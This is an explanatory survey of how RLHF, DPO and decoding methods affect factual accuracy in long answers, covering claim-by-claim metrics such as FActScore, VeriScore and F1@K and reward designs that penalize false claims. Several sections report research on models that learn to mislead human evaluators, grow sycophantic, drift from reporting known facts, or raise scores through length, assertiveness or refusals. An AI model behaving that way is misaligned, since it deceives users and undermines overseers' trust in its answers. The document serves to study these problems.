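# RLHF, DPO and decoding methods compared for factual accuracy in long answers

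## What are the three approaches, and how is the accuracy of a long answer measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It can write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what it writes is false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, and also use the term for statements that the reference evidence does not support. The problem is worst in long answers, such as biographies and medical explanations, because each one contains dozens of separate statements. Researchers try to make long answers more accurate with three kinds of methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and decoding methods. RLHF and DPO retrain the model, while decoding methods change only how the trained model picks its words.

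### How a model writes, and where each approach intervenes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is a product over the steps:

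$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written, and $\pi$ for the policy, reinforcement learning's term for the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2 (the numbers are invented). A program that always takes the most probable token will write "Canberra". A program that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will write "Sydney" one time in five. Neither program looks anything up. Once "Sydney" is in the text, every later token depends on it, so the model may well make further errors, such as placing the parliament building beside Sydney's harbour.

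The probabilities come from training, which usually consists of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then RLHF (Huang and Chen, 2024, *FactAlign*). Pre-training and SFT both train the model to make the text in a dataset as probable as possible. Pre-training uses a vast and varied body of text, and SFT uses a much smaller collection of instructions with example answers for the model to imitate. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, while SFT mainly teaches it to follow instructions. If the example answers in SFT contain facts that pre-training did not cover, the model learns to answer confidently where it has little knowledge, and it may do the same with new questions.

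RLHF uses human preferences to train a model. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score new answers. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. However, Wang and colleagues point out that annotators tend to favour the responses they like over the accurate ones.

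DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer ranked above the other. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. To improve accuracy, researchers can rank the answers in each pair by accuracy, for instance by preferring the one with fewer errors.

Decoding methods act when the model chooses each word. In the Australian example, one such method would compare the model's final probabilities with those from an earlier layer, and favour the city whose probability had grown more between the two. Other methods edit the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the probabilities. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) treats the two as separate families, but "decoding method" covers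 both here because both change the output for a particular request without changing the model's weights.

The training algorithm and the signal that drives it are separate choices. RLHF ordinarily takes its signal from human preferences, and DPO can too. But an automatic fact-checker can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning or rank the pairs for DPO. So if a model trained with DPO on fact-checked pairs is more accurate than one trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, the choice of algorithm may not have contributed to the difference.

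### Why long answers are hard to grade

Short answers are comparatively easy to grade. If a question asks for the year of a battle, the grader compares the answer with the recorded year. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) grade short answers this way, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A request such as "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England" has no single reference answer, because many different texts would be good responses. Wang and colleagues observe that many studies avoid this difficulty by restricting models to yes or no, a short phrase or a list.

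A single verdict on a long answer is also not very informative. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A rule that fails any text containing an error would therefore fail nearly everything. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies that would both score zero under this rule, although two thirds of the statements are supported in one and only a tenth in the other.

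Some sentences make no claim that a grader could check. For example, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, quote an answer that likens betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. Advice, opinions and hypothetical cases raise the same difficulty, and how often they appear depends on the task. In GPT-4's answers, Song and colleagues found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies, about one in everyday chatbot conversations, and 0.03 in short stories.

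A long answer can be accurate but still leave out important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I that is accurate but breaks off before explaining how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. To penalise such omissions systematically, a grader would need a list of everything that belongs in the biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that finding all the relevant facts for a question is so difficult that most automatic methods concentrate on whether the stated facts are right.

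### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a long answer by splitting it into separate claims and grading each one. For example, if a model writes that Jensen Huang founded the chip company NVIDIA in 1995 in California, the founder and place are correct, but the year should be 1993.

First, a language model extracts atomic claims from the sentence, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The three claims here are that Huang founded NVIDIA, that it was founded in 1995, and that it was founded in California. The checker then retrieves evidence for each claim from an encyclopedia or a search engine, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Two of the three claims are supported, so the sentence scores two thirds.

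Min and colleagues first used human checkers to measure accuracy. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, then paid freelancers to revise a machine-generated list of the claims in each biography and check each claim against English Wikipedia. The average share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check.

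Because of that cost, they also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, adds them to a prompt with the claim and the question "True or False?", and records which of the two replies the judging model assigns a higher probability. For each of the three systems, the best variant's average score came within two percentage points of the human score. The judging model is less accurate on individual claims, but some of its errors cancel out over a whole collection of biographies.

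### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

This measure is called FActScore, and two later systems, SAFE and VeriScore, adapt it to other subjects. All three remain in use, and *EAVer* (2026) compares a new checker with them as the established pipelines. The three systems differ in where their evidence comes from and which claims they count.

FActScore counts every claim it extracts and checks each one against Wikipedia. It uses biographies, which suit this method because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and the relevant Wikipedia page is known in advance. Even a claim as vague as "His notable film credits include The Game" can be checked, because the page identifies who "he" is.

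SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Jerry Wei and colleagues published it in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Some questions are about particular objects and others about concepts, and they call for answers of several paragraphs. SAFE has a language model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The model then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. For each relevant claim, it writes search queries one at a time, with access to the earlier results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE uses five queries per claim and bases its verdict on the snippets Google displays, not the full pages. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes the outcome as counts of supported, unsupported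 and irrelevant claims.

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, also relies on Google but extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model processes the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and gives the judge up to ten results. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

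| | Evidence | Claims counted | Allowance for missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | all extracted claims | none |
| SAFE | Google Search | claims the model judges relevant | yes, through a target number $K$ |
| VeriScore | Google Search | verifiable claims | yes, through a target number $K$ |

The two measures also count claims differently. VeriScore would treat the NVIDIA sentence as one claim with three parts, and a claim is supported only if all its parts are. The wrong year would therefore lose the sentence all its credit under VeriScore, but only a third under FActScore. Because 60% on one measure is not equivalent to 60% on the other, comparisons between models make sense only when they use the same measure.

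VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive, so a score of 55% does not mean that 45% of a model's claims are false. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176 and contradicted only 9. The evidence for the other 135 was inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim.

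### Precision, detail level and F1@K

Let $T$ be the number of claims that the checker extracts from an answer and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is the supported share:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

FActScore is the average of $P$ over the prompts that a model answers. It excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. A model can also raise its score by stating only the few facts most likely to be right.

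The detail level is $S$ itself, the number of supported claims. It differs from length because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model can lengthen an answer with hallucinations, which add words and claims but don't raise $S$. Detail level doesn't penalize false claims, just as precision doesn't penalize omissions.

SAFE introduced a measure that combines the two, and VeriScore took it over. It begins with a substitute for the missing list of relevant facts. The evaluator fixes a number $K$ of supported claims that a full answer ought to contain, and defines recall as progress towards that number:

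$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K} \quad \text{if } S > 0, \qquad F_1@K = 0 \quad \text{if } S = 0$$

Supported claims beyond $K$ earn no further recall. (The recall formula printed in *FactAlign* has $T$ in place of $S$, which would let false claims count towards recall. The version above is the one in VeriScore.)

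Suppose the evidence supports 9 of the 10 claims in a short answer and 30 of the 40 claims in a long answer to the same question.

| Measure | Short answer (9 of 10) | Long answer (30 of 40) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.75 | short |
| Detail level | 9 | 30 | long |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | short |
| F1@11 | 0.86 | 0.86 | tie |
| F1@26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | long |
| F1@100 | 0.16 | 0.43 | long |

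The short answer has higher precision, but the long one has a much higher detail level. Which one has the higher F1@K depends on $K$. At $K = 26$, the short answer reaches only 9/26 of the target, a recall of 0.35, so its F1 is 0.50. The long answer exceeds the target, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.86. The two tie exactly at $K = 11$, and the short answer scores higher when $K$ is smaller and the long one when $K$ is larger.

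These values of $K$ are close to the ones in use. Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each kind of task, at the median number of claims the tested models produced, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes the median of the supported claims instead, which cannot be higher. Huang and Chen use 100 for LongFact questions, after telling the model to give as many details and examples as possible. None of these numbers measures what a reader wants to know about a subject. VERIFACT, a later method mentioned in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), is meant to address this by checking an answer against a reference set of facts, but somebody has to draw up such a set for every question.

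The formulas also don't show which of the two answers is better. The short answer has one unsupported claim and the long one has ten. A patient reading about a drug might reasonably prefer the short answer, while a student collecting leads for an essay might prefer the long one. Every measure in the table gives each claim equal weight, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong founding date for the manufacturer.

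The same trade-off appears in actual models. Min and colleagues found that precision drops from the earlier to the later parts of a biography. They suggest that training texts mention the early facts, such as nationality and profession, most often, and that early errors lead to later ones. A model that stopped sooner would therefore gain precision without becoming more reliable about the facts it states. They also found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equal in precision, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. Precision alone would not show that difference, so they recommend reporting it with the number of claims and the refusal rate.

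### Truth and faithfulness

Accuracy here means agreement with the world. Much of the literature on hallucination instead concerns faithfulness to a document that the user supplies. Wang and colleagues trace the word back to summarization, where a hallucination was content that the source text did not support. An answer can be accurate without being faithful, or faithful without being accurate. Huang imagines a model that is asked who holds an office today and given a passage that names the previous holder. Copying the name from the passage would be faithful but wrong, and the correct name would have no support in the passage. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may be true, but it counts as a hallucination if the source text does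 not mention it.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from truth by the evidence a grader needs. The supplied document is enough to check faithfulness, but checking truth requires an outside source. Claim-based scoring uses Wikipedia or Google search results, so strictly speaking it measures agreement with that source. Min and colleagues explicitly define their score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy. They assume that the source does not contradict itself and that whether it supports a claim is beyond debate. These assumptions are reasonable enough for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but less so for contested questions in medicine or history.

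This comparison of RLHF, DPO and decoding methods concerns the truth of answers that models write from memory, meaning from what their weights retain of the training text. Amatya and colleagues, for instance, give most of their models only the question or instruction. The checker searches for evidence after the answer is written, and the model that wrote it never receives the results.

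## What does ordinary RLHF do to factual accuracy?

Ordinary RLHF tends to remove the errors that human raters notice, and it can make other errors more common. Its training signal comes from the raters' choices between answers, and no step checks an answer against the facts. The best-documented example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. GPT-3 is long obsolete and its error rates don't reflect those of current models, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the whole procedure and compares models from each stage.

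### From human choices to a trained policy

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce the SFT model. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per set. In each pair, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

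$$\Pr(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising

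$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose choices they had left out of training, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly. The labelers themselves agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

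The last stage trains the policy, $\pi_\phi$, which begins as a copy of the SFT model. Its weights $\phi$ change so as to maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

The average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty lowers the score when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the SFT model did, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Without it, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. In InstructGPT, human ratings were poor when $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty isn't specific to accuracy, because it keeps the policy close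 to the SFT model's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI maximised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). As the policy writes an answer, a further network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect. If the outcome is better than the estimate, the token has a positive advantage, $A_t$, and PPO makes that token more probable. To keep each update small, PPO maximises

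$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one round does not increase PPO's objective any further. The reward model gives one score to the whole answer, so if a biography with thirty correct claims and two false ones scores high, training may reinforce the false claims along with the correct ones.

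InstructGPT's main version, PPO-ptx, adds a training term that rewards the policy for predicting pre-training text. OpenAI included it because plain PPO had worsened performance on several standard language tests.

### Why the reward misses errors that raters miss

Neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the objective contains a term for factual accuracy. If two biographies differ only in one date, and no rater notices that one of the dates is wrong, raters will prefer each one half the time. The reward model then learns to score them equally, and training does nothing to correct the date.

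The outcome is worse if raters also prefer the wrong answer's style. In an invented example, raters catch the error with probability $q$ and then always choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose by style, and the wrong answer wins 60% of the time. The correct answer therefore wins with probability $q + 0.4(1-q)$.

The effect on the policy follows from the objective. The distribution that maximises it has a known form:

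$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. If the SFT model writes the wrong answer 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Errors that raters catch | Correct answer wins | Reward of correct answer minus wrong one | Wrong answers after training (30% before) |
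|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | −0.41 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | −0.16 | 68% |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 1 in 4 | 55% | +0.20 | 5% |

Training improves accuracy if raters catch more than one error in six and reduces it if they catch fewer. Near that threshold, small differences in the catch rate change the policy a lot, and a smaller $\beta$ would make those changes larger. These values are for the exact optimum, and a real PPO run may stop well short of it.

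Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same mechanism for the related fault of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They show that whether training increases or decreases agreement depends on the covariance, under the model before training, between agreeing with the user and receiving a high reward. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. They also work out when annotator bias creates such a gap under Bradley-Terry. The algebra would be the same for any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it contains a false date. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user, and they derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising. A similar penalty for false claims would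 need a way to detect them.

Raters seldom have time to catch errors in long answers. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts. If all of these answers had been biographies, checking every claim would have cost between $500,000 and $1.2 million at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases. It also told the labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness during training, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation.

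### What happened to hallucinations in InstructGPT

According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, about half as often as GPT-3, which did so in 41%. GPT-3 had received neither SFT nor RLHF, so this comparison measures the combined effect of both stages. Finding the effect of reinforcement learning alone requires comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model from which it started. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives a separate figure for each model.

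| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up content, closed-domain tasks, all model sizes | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA answers that are true, largest models | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA answers that are true and informative, largest models | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

In OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement, SFT cut the hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks from 41.4% to 7.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.2%. The InstructGPT paper gives the final rate as 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference, but both figures are more than double the SFT model's rate.

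The increase doesn't show that InstructGPT knew less about the world, because closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, test whether a model stays within a supplied text. Labelers also marked only whether each answer contained any hallucination, and a longer answer has more places for one. The labelers' own example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts they had written themselves and 88 for customers' prompts. A model that imitates such answers has little room to invent anything, so brevity may account for part of the SFT model's low rate.

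On TruthfulQA, by contrast, RLHF improved results. The benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and models trained as judges grade the answers. The SFT model gave true answers about half the time, but nearly half of those were uninformative, whereas almost all of InstructGPT's true answers were also informative. PPO without the pre-training term did slightly better than InstructGPT, with 75.5% of answers true and 75.2% both true and informative. Raters have a fair chance of recognising popular myths, which may help explain why training on preferences worked well here.

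Even this result depends on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the largest SFT model gave true answers 85.2% of the time and InstructGPT only 61.0%. The SFT model scored higher mainly because it said little. Only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 31.5% of InstructGPT's. The smallest InstructGPT model was also an exception, because human graders found it slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

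TruthfulQA answers are also short, so OpenAI's figures don't show how RLHF affects the accuracy of a page-long biography written from memory. They are not enough to conclude that RLHF reduces or increases hallucination in general.

### Confidence, length and format

Confident wording can hide errors from raters. For a 2023 paper, researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked people to annotate the errors. Assertiveness distorted the annotations, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, provides preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness disproportionately.

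Asking raters to identify errors, instead of asking which answer they like, may not remove the bias, because their error labels also depend partly on tone.

Raters can also make a model hedge too much. OpenAI told its labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged excessively because its reward model learned the labelers' preference for hedging. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can accurately predict the result. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described several theories, attributed some to experts, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them, without pointing out that the question was absurd.

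Length has a similar effect on the reward. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports experiments on three datasets in which RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. Part of the measured improvement in answers from PPO may therefore be due to length. Extra length can also reduce factual accuracy, because precision falls towards the end of a biography and a policy that earns reward by writing more may extend its answers into the material it has learned least well.

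Automatic judges have these preferences too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as evaluators, and found an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. It traced the biases to the training data of widely used reward models, and suggested that ordinary RLHF magnifies small quirks in that data.

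A preference for vagueness makes accuracy harder to measure. "She received several awards for her work" is much harder to get wrong than the name and year of a particular prize, so a policy that learns to write such sentences could keep its precision high while telling the reader less. Win rates are also a poor measure of accuracy if the judge and the reward model both favour long, structured answers, because training will then raise the win rate whether or not the answers become more accurate.

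### Persuasive answers and known facts

According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the usual training reward leads a model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when its answer is wrong. To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models on a perfect one, which rewarded a question-answering model only for a correct answer and a programming model only for a program that passed every test.

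Correctness rose with the perfect reward, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the model had not been trained to write better explanations, so many were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. The researchers conclude that the perfect reward has fewer side effects. The experiment also shows why approval is a poor measure of accuracy, since a model can become more accurate without becoming more convincing.

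The perfect reward in this experiment depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the accuracy of the separate claims in the explanation. A long biography has no such final answer, so a comparable reward would have to be based on the accuracy of many individual claims.

The more recent *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's claims with the information it had been given, which was positive, negative or unknown. The association between the two, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.278 to 0.334. Multiple-choice questions about the model's beliefs suggested that the training had made it less committed to reporting the facts rather than confused about them.

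That training aimed at immediate user satisfaction, which gives a model a clear incentive to make pleasant claims. That incentive is weaker in a biography of a long-dead scientist, where the model also has to recall the facts instead of reading them in the prompt. The result is good evidence that a preference reward can weaken the link between the facts available to a model and the claims it makes, but it doesn't show how often this causes errors in long answers from memory.

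In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) aligned models with general-purpose preference data and tested them on toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They found that RLHF does not automatically make a model more trustworthy and often makes it less so. They also propose estimating how much each training example contributes to these results, which could help identify comparisons that reward the wrong behaviour. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also found that the standard sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning often produces more false facts, although some of the increase begins in SFT.

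### Raters with the evidence in front of them

Human feedback can do more for factual accuracy when raters have sources to check. Two systems from 2021 and 2022 were designed to make this checking easier.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trains a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect references while it prepares a long answer. The references make it easier for human evaluators to judge factual accuracy. The best version first learned to imitate people using the same browser. It then used rejection sampling, writing several answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. On questions from Reddit users, evaluators preferred its answers to those of the people it had imitated 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

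These win rates show that people liked the answers, which is only indirect evidence of accuracy. They also do not show a benefit from PPO, because rejection sampling selects among answers without changing the policy. Human preferences supplied the signal in both cases, but the algorithms differed.

GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), makes the evidence more specific by requiring the system to back its answer with a quotation. Software confirms that the quotation appears word for word in the source, and human raters judge whether it supports the answer. This is much less work for the raters than checking an unsupported answer from scratch. A reward model trained on their judgments brought large improvements, both when used to choose among finished answers and when used as the target for reinforcement learning. It also let the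 system decline to answer when the reward model's score was low.

In the invented example above, quotations would help raters catch a larger share of errors, so the reward could favour the correct answer instead of the wrong one. But raters use a quotation to judge whether the source supports the answer, and the source can itself be wrong. Both systems also look up their evidence before they answer, so part of any gain in accuracy may come from the search. Their results are a good reason to give raters better evidence, but a weaker reason to expect RLHF to improve the facts a model states from memory.

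## How can reinforcement learning be made to reward accuracy?

Ordinary RLHF has no term for accuracy in its reward, and the obvious remedy is to add one. In a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, argued that such a reward must separate right answers from wrong ones and also score a wrong answer lower than an admission of uncertainty. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

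### Why imitation teaches a model to guess

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman's lecture described a pre-trained model as holding a graph of facts from its training text, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to use that graph. Suppose an SFT example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". That fact is already in the graph, so the model learns to retrieve stored facts. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pre-training text never mentioned *Solo*, the graph doesn't contain the answer, and training on the correct title teaches the model to guess confidently.

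Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the people who write the example answers don't know which facts the model has, so they can't leave out the harmful examples. Training a small model on a larger model's answers has the same drawback. The small model learns to make up facts that only the larger one knew, and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

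In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a score. A lucky guess may earn a reward, but most made-up answers are wrong, so guessing scores poorly over many questions. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

The size of the penalty determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model would be right with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering is

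$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-c) = p - c(1-p)$$

Answering pays only when this is above 0, the reward for abstaining, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 3/4. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.6 = +0.2$ and should answer. At 70%, its expected score is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, and it should abstain. With $c = 1$ the threshold is 1/2, and with $c = 0$ it is zero because wrong guesses are not penalized.

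The reward depends on how often the model's answers are right, so training doesn't require a list of the facts the model has learned. The model does need some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't. Schulman thinks language models have such a signal, at least for simple questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested two reward schemes on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, using trivia and multiple-choice questions. They first trained the model using PPO with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being correct is above 3/5. In a second version, abstaining also scored −3, so a guess could never do worse than an abstention. As the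 questions became less familiar, the first model abstained more often, while the second increasingly guessed at random.

Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning can't reward an abstention the model never produces. Kang and colleagues therefore started from SFT models that already abstained about 40% of the time on trivia and 50% on multiple choice. Reinforcement learning then taught the models when to abstain.

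### Is reinforcement learning really necessary?

Goldberg concludes that supervised training can't teach this behaviour and that reinforcement learning is required. Another experiment by Kang and colleagues weakens that claim. They asked the pre-trained model each trivia question 12 times, and if more than six answers were wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the SFT data with "I don't know". The resulting model gave mostly correct answers to familiar questions and increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's abstentions no longer depended on how familiar the question was. So supervised training can teach a model when to abstain if someone first measures which questions it can answer.

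Teaching a model by example to withhold what it doesn't know is harder with long answers. A biography of an obscure scientist may contain some facts the model knows and others it doesn't, so answering only "I don't know" would leave out the facts it knows. A training example would have to include only those facts, and collecting such examples is expensive. With reinforcement learning, the trainers only have to score what the model writes.

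Readers of Goldberg's post raised two further objections. One was that InstructGPT hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone. That is a fair reason not to credit reinforcement learning in itself with improving accuracy, but it doesn't test Schulman's proposal, because OpenAI's reward had no set penalty for a false statement. The other was that fine-tuning can change all the weights in a network, so the model might just learn that the film is called *Solo*. Goldberg had allowed for this. Memorising one answer does no harm, but it doesn't help with other questions, and the model may carry the habit of guessing over to them.

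In a long answer, the threshold rule applies to each claim separately. With $c = 3$, a model that has 90% confidence in a scientist's profession and 50% confidence in her birth year should state the profession and leave out the year. Ranking two whole biographies is a poor way to teach this. Schulman noted that a ranking-based reward doesn't measure how much more correct one answer is than another. A better reward would have to depend on which parts of the answer are wrong.

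### Human feedback on each sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each type of error that people marked in answers. One model scores each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scores each sentence for incorrect or unverifiable facts, and a third scores the whole answer for missing information.

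In one of their examples, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The model replies that it takes longer, and adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. A conventional reward model might give the whole answer −0.35, which would penalize the true second sentence as well as the first. The factual reward model gives the first sentence −0.5 and the second +0.5.

PPO receives these scores as the text unfolds. The reward for token $t$ is

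$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the reward models, $j$ runs over the segments that each one scores, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of a segment. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each score is applied at the end of its segment. The weight $w_k$ sets how much an error type matters, and the last term is the KL penalty relative to the starting model, $\pi_{\text{init}}$. Trainers who care most about false statements can raise the weight of the factual reward model.

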